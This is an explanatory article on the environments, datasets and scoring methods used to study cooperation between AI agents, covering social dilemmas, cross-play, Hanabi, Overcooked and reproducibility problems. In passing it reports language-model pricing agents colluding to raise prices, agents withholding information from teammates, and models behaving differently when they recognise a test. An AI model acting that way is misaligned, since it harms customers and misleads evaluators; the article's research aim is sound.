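# Shared Environments and Datasets for Research on Cooperation Between AI Agents

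## What must researchers on cooperation between AI agents share?

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with each other and with people so that all of them benefit. In much of this research, experimenters put several AI agents into a game or simulated world and record whether they help each other, misread each other's intentions or end up in conflict. Another group can check or build on such a result only if it has the same game, the same scoring and the same partners for the agent under test. The field therefore depends on shared environments, benchmarks, testbeds and datasets.

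### Agents and principals

An agent is a system that observes, decides and acts over several steps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the individual, group or other entity that an agent acts for. A company that sets five agents to work on one piece of software is the principal of all five. When a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent, the setting is multi-principal, because there are two principals and nobody controls both sides. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, describes most present-day systems as teams under a single principal, with multi-principal systems beginning to emerge.

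*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" coordination, between a principal and its own agent, from "horizontal" coordination, between principals who want different things. Obedience solves only part of the problem, because two agents that carry out their principals' wishes perfectly will still clash if those wishes are incompatible.

The experiments use two kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment. Training produces a policy, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the method, defines as a rule that turns an agent's history of observations and actions into probabilities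 for its next action. A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions, usually with tools and a memory attached. It receives a description of the situation as text and may never have played the game before. To rerun an experiment, another laboratory needs the trained network for a reinforcement-learning agent, or the exact model, instructions, tools and memory contents for a language-model agent.

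### An environment is a game

An environment is the software that fixes who plays, what they see, what they can do, what follows and what they earn. *PettingZoo* (2020), the paper behind a software library of multi-agent environments, gives the formal version, a "partially observable stochastic game". It has these parts:

- $N$ agents, and a set $S$ of possible states of the world, with a starting state $s_0$;
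- for each agent $i$, a set $A_i$ of actions;
- a transition function $P$, which gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$;
- for each agent, a reward function $R_i$;
- for each agent, a set $\Omega_i$ of possible observations and a function $O_i$ that gives the probability of each.

At each step, every agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then updates its state, and the agents receive their rewards. "Partially observable" means that an agent's observation may not include the full state.

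The smallest useful example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has two players and two actions, cooperate and defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. A game like this, in which each player is tempted to do something that hurts everyone if all do it, is called a social dilemma.

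Even for the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers need to share the payoffs as well as the name. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the lone defector 4 instead of 5. Dafoe and colleagues use 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 1.5 for the defector and −0.5 for the cooperator. These are the same game on different scales, since subtracting 1 from each of Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs and halving the result gives Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs. The version with a 5 is a different game, and the difference shows when the players meet repeatedly.

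Suppose both players use the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, and each round's rewards count for a fraction $\gamma$ as much as the previous round's. Cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's 4 in place of the 5, the threshold falls to 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.4$, two laboratories using these different payoffs could correctly report opposite results about whether grim trigger sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

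Observations matter as much as payoffs. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that the environment determines what each observation contains, and that other agents' actions may be left out. If the software hides both the partner's last move and the payoff that would reveal it, no agent can defect in response to a defection.

### Common, mixed and opposed interests

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so coordination is the only problem. Hammond and colleagues stress that this means identical preferences over outcomes, which is stricter than symmetry. For example, two agents who both want a prize that only one can win are in symmetrical positions but have opposed interests. Zero-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker, are the opposite extreme, where one side's gain is the other's loss. All games between these extremes are mixed-motive games, including the Prisoner's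 Dilemma.

Games that mix common and conflicting interests are by far the largest group. Two-player games with two actions each come in 144 distinct forms if one considers only how each player ranks the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning researchers had focused more on pure conflict than researchers in other fields. In a citation analysis that used keywords as a rough proxy for the type of game, Dafoe and colleagues found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent research.

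The skew had a good technical reason. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing which opponents it will face. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against both a beginner and a champion.

Common-payoff games also allow cooperation, but two sources give reasons to concentrate on mixed motives. *Mixed Motive Settings*, teaching material from the Cooperative AI Foundation (a UK charity that funds research on cooperation problems involving AI), argues that companies already have commercial incentives to make fully cooperative teams work. Hammond and colleagues expect failures of pure coordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, whereas more capable agents with conflicting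 aims may produce worse outcomes.

Even a small conflict between agents' goals can lead to a bad outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower choice determines the quality of the service. Each agent earns the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each earns 9. But an agent that drops to 6 earns 10, its partner then does best by dropping to 5, and this continues until both choose 0. That is the only equilibrium, and each agent earns 2. The service is worthless even though both agents cared almost entirely about its quality. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed this problem.

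### Environment, benchmark, testbed, dataset

These four words name different things, though people in the field use them loosely. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written as a program, is an environment. It becomes a benchmark when someone adds a fixed test procedure and a score, so that results from different groups can be compared.

DeepMind's Melting Pot shows what that addition involves. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) builds each test scenario from a "substrate", the physical part of the world (its map, objects and rules of motion), and a "background population" of other agents. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents first meet the background population in the test and cannot learn during it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this arrangement and typically mixes the unfamiliar agents with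 familiar ones from the population under test.

A testbed, or sandbox, is a contained platform for running and watching many agents under conditions close to real use. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for platforms on which agents built from the most advanced models interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and communication channels. The Foundation cites earlier work including *Generative Agents* (2023) by Park and colleagues, which simulates a town whose residents are language-model characters. This is about the closest early example of such a platform, though the Foundation counts it among settings with "important limitations".

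A dataset is a record of past interaction. Researchers have trained agents on records of people playing Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen, and Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. Records are easy to copy and never change, but they can't show how a player would respond to a situation that never came up. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah summarises an example from Jesse Clifton, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk. One player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses; a refusal leaves both with nothing. The records show that a certain player always refuses less than $4. It may be building a reputation for later rounds, or it may have committed itself never to take an unfair deal. Both explanations fit the records, however long they run, but they predict opposite responses to an offer of $1 in a game played only once, so someone has to play against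 that player to find out which is true.

### Why the partners belong to the test

Two laboratories that test a single agent in the same maze with the same scoring measure the same thing. With several agents, they may measure different things if they supply different partners. For example, suppose both laboratories compare two agents over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent always defects, and the other plays "tit for tat", cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. In Laboratory A, the partner always cooperates, so the defector earns 50 and tit for tat earns 30. In Laboratory B, the partner itself plays tit for tat, so the defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while tit for tat still earns 30. The ranking reverses even though both laboratories use identical game code.

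Agents can fail to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment in which two language-model drivers had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of yielding to the right and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. A vision model described each scene to both drivers. The unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The models are old, the sample is small, and the experimenters deliberately chose conventions that clash, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real agents would fail. But the experiment does show that two agents with the same goal can fail together most of the time when each follows a different, sensible convention. This is why the field distinguishes self-play,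 where an agent meets copies of itself, from cross-play, where it meets partners that others made.

A laboratory that publishes only its environment has published only part of its experiment, because other laboratories also need its partner agents in runnable form. Building good test sets also takes a lot of work, which is another reason to build them once and share them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* contrasts the labour of making new test environments with the much lighter work of labelling a set of images.

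### The agenda of 2020 and 2021

Much of this work follows a programme set out by Dafoe and colleagues, who name four things that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They introduce each with a small game, and each requires different features in an environment.

The paper's example of why understanding matters is two researchers choosing what to work on. One strictly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with either problem so long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know what the colleague wants, they may choose different problems, which leaves both worse off. To test understanding, an environment has to give agents private information and partners whose preferences vary, because agents don't need to work out what a partner wants if every partner wants the same thing.

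Agents that know the payoffs may still need to communicate in order to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for hare gets 0, and one who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2. Against a partner who chooses by coin toss, going for the stag yields −0.1 on average, so a cautious hunter goes for hare even though both would prefer to catch the stag together. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, both will go for the stag. The environment therefore needs a message channel, whose capacity and delay are part of the rules.

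Talk fails when each side wants to mislead the other. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one can visibly commit to driving straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the commitment has to be conditional. If one player commits to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other can choose only between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. An environment can test commitment only if it includes actions that bind later actions, such as signing a contract that the software enforces.

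AI agents can also cooperate in a way that people can't, because one program can read another's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. It is an equilibrium for both players to submit this program, but cooperation fails if their code differs even trivially. A more robust program cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the action it takes in the simulation. Both programs work only in environments that let agents read each other's code.

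Institutions are the rules and norms around a game, including those that change its payoffs. A fine of more than 2 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the partner did. Reputation links one encounter to the next, so testing it requires persistent identities and repeated meetings, usually among more than two players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* extends this work to language-model agents and examines how to make cooperation stable by redesigning the interaction, without changing the agents' goals.

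Small games are useful because they isolate one difficulty at a time, but this also limits them. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for finding out which properties of agents cause which outcomes, and then testing agents for those properties. This seems right as a warning against collecting more cooperation rates from one payoff matrix, but the matrix can still help researchers check that a method works at all.

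In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they believe cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and they want more work on cooperative games, complex social spaces and norms. Shah agreed with the aims but doubted the comment's preference for multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperation between AI systems, and thought fine-tuning a large language model with human judgments of what is cooperative might work better. Later events support Shah's doubt, at least about which agents need testing, since the testbeds that funders now ask for are meant for agents built on frontier models.

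Dafoe and colleagues discuss benchmarks only briefly in their 2020 paper and propose none. They ask for training environments, tasks and domains in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". Meeting all four criteria is hard. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to measure but nearly trivial, since a two-line strategy plays it well. A rich simulated society avoids that problem, but cooperation in it is hard to measure. Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether researchers could build environments to test an agent's disposition to coerce, because the skills that make a promise credible also make a threat credible. They don't say how to turn "measurable" into an actual score. The Cooperative AI Foundation later included new benchmark environments and "metrics of cooperative success" among the things it would fund.

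## How can cooperation be scored?

The simplest score adds up what everyone earns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the total is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. These totals mean little outside this one game, so researchers often rescale payoffs so that 0 stands for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. With these payoffs:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{mean payoff} - 1}{3 - 1}$$

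*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, rescales payoffs this way to average results over several games. A single agent's score can fall outside the range, as when the lone defector scores 2 and its victim −0.5.

### What the average hides

When one agent exploits the other, the pair averages 2.5 and scores 0.75. This score is high for an interaction that leaves one agent with nothing, and very different histories of play can produce it. The table compares five ways of playing four rounds and includes a measure of equality, explained below, and the share of moves that were cooperative.

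| Four rounds of play | Mean payoff | Normalised score | Equality | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Both cooperate three times and defect once | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 50% |
| One exploits the other every time | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both always defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The equality measure comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard economic measure of inequality. If agent $i$ earns $R_i$ in total and there are $N$ agents, then

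$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

If an exploiter earns 20 over four rounds while its partner earns 0, $E = 1 - 40/80 = 0.5$. With non-negative payoffs the minimum is $1/N$, so this is the lowest value two players can reach. Among twelve players the minimum is about 0.08, so an equality of 0.5 indicates much milder exploitation than it does in a pair. Equality also can't replace the average payoff, since two agents that always defect earn the same amount.

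The equality measure also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. When only one player defects, equality is 0.5 with Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs but 0 with Dafoe and colleagues' rescaled version of the same game. The normalised score is 0.5 in both versions.

Adding up payoffs raises an older problem from economics, whether one player's point is worth as much as another's. If we multiply the first player's payoffs by ten, its incentives don't change, but mutual cooperation now totals 33, and the outcome in which it exploits its partner totals 50. Normalising each player's payoffs separately before averaging restores the scores of 1 and 0.75, but assumes that moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is worth the same to both. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) avoids comparing payoffs between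 players. Its scenarios define cooperation in advance, and the score depends on the proportion of agents that cooperate.

### Sharing a resource over time

Perolat and colleagues wanted to describe groups that share a resource, and argued that no single number could do it. In their game, agents collect apples, which regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues tracked four quantities:

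- efficiency, the total reward the group collects per time step;
- equality, as above;
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards;
- peace, the average number of agents that are not sitting out a penalty.

A group that harvests steadily throughout a 1,000-step episode has a sustainability of about 500. If it harvests at an even rate but exhausts the apples by step 500, it scores about 250. Sustainability does not measure how many apples are harvested. A group in which each agent picks a single apple at step 900 would score 900, so the measure is useful only alongside efficiency.

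The agents began by moving at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes of training, they harvested so well that they destroyed the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Efficiency and sustainability then recovered to slightly above their original levels because the agents had learned to shoot each other, which left fewer of them in the game to pick apples. Peace fell steadily throughout the recovery, but someone who looked only at efficiency and sustainability might conclude that the agents had learned restraint.

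Agents can also receive equal rewards for unequal work. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the measures of efficiency and equality and adds two more, the total labour that agents put into a public good and how evenly they share that labour. These two measures distinguish a group in which one member does all the work from one in which everybody contributes.

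Other measures describe behaviour directly. *M3-BENCH* (2026) calculates several from the log of a game, including the cooperation rate, how closely an agent's move follows its opponent's previous one, and how often it returns to cooperation after the opponent defects. Unlike equality, the cooperation rate distinguishes the second and third rows of the table above. However, someone has to decide which actions count as cooperative, which is trivial in the Prisoner's Dilemma but contentious in a simulated town. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) argue that evaluators often take an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach and that existing formal definitions lead to erroneous conclusions, and they propose their own formal measure.

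### Self-play, cross-play and strangers

All these scores depend on who the partner is. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that must swerve to avoid a collision. They pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right. A robot that trains with a copy of itself settles on one side at random. In the table below, a safe pass earns 1 and a crash earns 0.

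| | Second robot swerves left | Second robot swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot swerves left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First robot swerves right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one training run produced a left-swerving pair and another a right-swerving pair. The cells on the diagonal of the table give the scores of robots paired with their training partners, and their mean is the self-play score, here 1. The other cells give the scores of robots paired across runs, and their mean is the cross-play score, here 0. A large gap between the two scores indicates that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions. Over many runs, about half of the robots would choose each side, so mixed pairs would crash about half the time. A laboratory that trained only two pairs would have an even chance of getting the same convention twice, and would then find no gap.

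Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an almost equally large gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. Out of a maximum score of 25, agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs of the same method. Because Hanabi's card colours are interchangeable, the researchers' remedy, "other-play", shuffles them separately for each player during training, so a private code such as "a blue hint means discard" stops working. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

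Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two bots. The humans averaged 15.75 with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a bot trained by ordinary self-play. Yet the self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with bots that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. Its high score with such similar bots was therefore poor evidence of how well it would play with people. Hu and colleagues treat high cross-play as necessary for success with humans, which seems about right.

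In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents from different programmers' code would do worse together than agents from different seeds. They wrote 22 variants of other-play and trained each with eight seeds on the cooperative game Yokai, then discarded 11 variants that played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 for agents from the same variant and 4.85 for agents from different variants, so differences in code had no detectable effect. This is reassuring about one algorithm in one game, but a single team wrote all the variants, and independent teams' code may diverge more.

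Even a perfect agent's score can depend entirely on its partners. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who can't agree beforehand should both pull the tenth, because it is the only one that stands out. An agent that pulls it scores 0.9 with a partner that reasons the same way, but zero with a partner trained by self-play, which will have settled on one of the other nine. Treutlein and colleagues therefore distinguish "zero-shot coordination", in which all the agents aim to work with strangers, from "ad hoc teamwork", in which one agent must fit into whatever team it meets.

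In a mixed-motive game, a stranger may try to exploit the agent. An evaluator can test the agent with a background population whose habits are known, as DeepMind's Melting Pot does. The Concordia evaluation's population included naive altruists, stubborn agents and conditional cooperators. *SODE* (2026) subtracts an agent's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time with both is easy to exploit, and its difference is zero. An agent that never cooperates also gets zero, so evaluators need to report the overall cooperation rate alongside the difference.

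### Inability and unwillingness

A low score could mean that an agent can't cooperate or that it tends not to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies, and a better model may be able to cooperate but still tend not to.

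One way to separate failures of cooperation from failures of competence is to automate the cooperative part of a task and score the agents on the rest. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested language-model agents that were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and could share information without losing anything themselves. Many groups did badly. When the experimenters automated the sharing, several widely used models performed almost perfectly, so they had understood the task and had been withholding information. A small bonus for the sender got these models to share, while models that lacked competence benefited more from explicit step-by-step protocols.

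High scores need the same scrutiny. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* warns that an agent may cooperate because it is too weak at strategy to notice that defecting would bring a higher payoff, and that this could give false reassurance about stronger agents. A simple check is to tell the agent to maximise its own payoff and pair it with a partner that always cooperates. If it still doesn't defect, its cooperation elsewhere is little evidence of a propensity to cooperate. Propensities are also hard to measure because language models react to the wording of a scenario and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

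*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that too much of a propensity can harm success as well as too little. For example, an agent that never forgives will get stuck in feuds, while one that always forgives invites exploitation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a method that allows for this. Annotators set a lower and an upper bound on the propensity each task calls for, and a statistical model estimates an agent's propensity from the tasks it handles well. The study that introduced the model covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for cooperation.

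The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan $347,424 for 2024–2026 to standardise how researchers evaluate cooperativeness in both reinforcement-learning and language-model agents. They want to measure outcomes, so that an agent gets credit for being creative and competent at promoting others' welfare as well as for caring about it. That suits a buyer choosing between agents, but it deliberately mixes capability with propensity, so a developer couldn't tell from a low score what to fix. The Foundation's list of grants, last updated in December 2024, includes no outputs from the project, and none appear to be public yet.

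### Cooperation at others' expense

Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are shops, cooperating means charging a high price, and defecting means undercutting. If both shops keep prices high, they get a perfect normalised score of 1 and perfect equality. Their customers pay more, but neither measure counts this loss because the customers aren't players.

AI agents can collude without anyone planning it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly innocuous phrases in their instructions substantially changed how far prices rose, and Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion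 in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion" and notes that Calvano and colleagues had already found it in 2020 with simple reinforcement-learning agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents colluded through quantities rather than prices. They chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the market between them.

Counting people outside the game can reverse which outcome scores higher. If two shops earn a total of 2 when both charge low prices and 6 when both charge high ones, collusion scores higher for the shops alone. But if their customers gain 8 from low prices and 2 from high ones, price competition scores higher overall, with a total of 10 against 8. The evaluator has to decide who counts before running the test, and most games in this literature include only the players. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it is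 particularly likely to fund metrics that distinguish desirable from undesirable uses of a capability. For instance, skill at making credible commitments would help parties maintain a cartel as much as a peace treaty.

### How reliable are the reported scores?

Even a well-chosen measure is of little use if the experiment is too small or the results are reported too selectively. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, all accepted for publication between 2016 and 2022. "Cooperative" here means common-payoff games. The dominant environments were the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), built on a combat video game, and the simpler multi-agent particle environment. Many papers used only one environment.

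A third of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many did not report how often agents were evaluated or over how many games. Reported results for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, differed widely on the same SMAC map, and accounting for software version, training time and every other detail in the papers explained only some of the differences. By 2021 the best win rates on most of the popular maps were at or near 100%, which left little room to tell good algorithms apart.

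SMAC has 23 maps, but researchers had not agreed on which subset to use for testing. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which covered 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX beat an older algorithm called VDN. They then picked six maps, two each from the easy, medium and hard groups, as many papers do. On those six, the two algorithms performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. An author could therefore have obtained either result by choosing which maps to include, without falsifying any data.

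Under their proposed protocol, researchers would by default train each algorithm ten times from scratch, pausing every 10,000 steps to test it over 32 games. They would then play 320 games with the best set of agents found in training, report 95% confidence intervals, and publish their code and raw data. To summarise results across several tasks, they would use the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The designers of each environment would name a compulsory minimum set of tasks.

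Ten runs may not be enough, though many researchers do fewer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues' finding that comparing plain averages from five runs on a set of Atari games produced false positives more than half the time. *Position* (2024) finds that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of runs for each environment. It recommends experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves instead of contests over which is best. Cross-play makes it easy to overstate the evidence, because eight training runs yield 28 pairs but only eight independent agents. Wolski and colleagues therefore count each run in only one pairing when they calculate their margins of error.

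In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) examined 29 further papers from April to December 2022 and found that practice had mostly not improved. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and a fifth didn't say how they had averaged their results. SMAC was still the most common environment by a wide margin, but researchers were using fewer of the easy maps. The check came too early to judge the protocol, which was only published in September 2022.

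Gorsane and colleagues limit their protocol to common-payoff games, and parts of it would mislead in a social dilemma. It normalises each result between the worst and best returns among the algorithms in the study, so the best of several algorithms that almost always defect could still score close to 1. The interquartile mean can also hide failed runs. If 16 of 20 runs end in full cooperation and four collapse into mutual defection, the ordinary mean is 0.8, but the interquartile mean is 1 because it discards the lowest quarter of runs, which includes all four failures. The protocol also asks for performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that reach each score and would show the four failures.

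## Which game environments test learning agents, and what has each shown?

Researchers have studied cooperation between learning agents mostly in a handful of games. Each centres on a different skill, such as guessing what a partner knows or limiting use of a shared resource. Researchers later found that agents could score highly in several of these games without the relevant skill, so they built second versions of those games to require it.

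### Hanabi: working out what a partner knows

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share a single score. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test of whether agents can reason about each other's beliefs and intentions.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for each card on a stack, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores zero if it loses all three.

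Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints. It starts with eight hint tokens and regains one for each of the first four stacks it completes. Of the 25 cards it doesn't need to play, at least eight will still be in players' hands at the end. That leaves 17 discards that can each regain a token, and 8 + 4 + 17 = 29. This isn't enough to tell players both the colour and the number of every card they should play, so good players also consider why a partner chose a particular hint.

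Experienced players use this reasoning in a move called the "finesse". Suppose Carl gives Ben a hint that makes Ben's red 2 look ready to play, although nobody has played the red 1. Anna, whose turn comes before Ben's, sees that he is about to play the 2 too early. Carl's hint makes sense only if Anna is holding the red 1, so she plays her newest card. Ben can then play his 2, so Carl's hint gets two cards played using one token.

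In 2019, learning agents played reasonably well with their training partners, though generally worse than the best hand-written bots, and were unreliable with unfamiliar partners. Other-play and its successors then closed most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The table gives average two-player scores from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

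| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra's program | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra's program, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
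| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Independent PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations. The high-entropy version rewards agents for varying their choices, which discourages private codes. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference player had made them. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote a Hanabi-playing program and revised it after test games. The hybrid is a neural network that learned by self-play while imitating that program.

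The high-entropy agents nearly match their self-play score in cross-play, but they score 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Cross-play between runs of one algorithm therefore no longer indicates how well agents handle the harder problem of playing with people. The low score is partly because the agents were not told these conventions, which human players agree on beforehand. Language models may have encountered the conventions in their training data. The four main models that Chirra and colleagues tested earned 83–89% of the available points when asked to recall them, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 12.09 without instructions may partly depend on memorized conventions. Chirra and colleagues used bots in place of people, so whether the hybrid would also succeed with human partners remains untested.

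Hanabi scores also depend on how researchers treat a lost game. The published rules give zero to a team that runs out of lives, but many earlier papers credited it with the cards it had already played. An agent that takes risks will look better under the second rule.

### Overcooked: adapting to another cook

In Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They fetch onions, fill a pot, plate the finished soup and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. The game tests whether an agent can divide the work with an unfamiliar partner, particularly a human, without getting in the way.

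Agents trained by self-play often failed at this. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report that when a person plays with the published agents and leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up the same onion, though they can do every step needed to make the soup.

Many researchers had treated such failures as failures of coordination, but Gessler and colleagues suspected that the agents had simply never encountered these situations. They trained ten agents in self-play, paired them with each other and saved every tenth state of the resulting games. They then trained agents in self-play from these saved states. No agent ever trained with another run's agent, so the runs couldn't develop shared conventions. In three of the five standard kitchens, ordinary self-play had left a large gap, and the new starting points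 removed much of it:

| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play after training from varied states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

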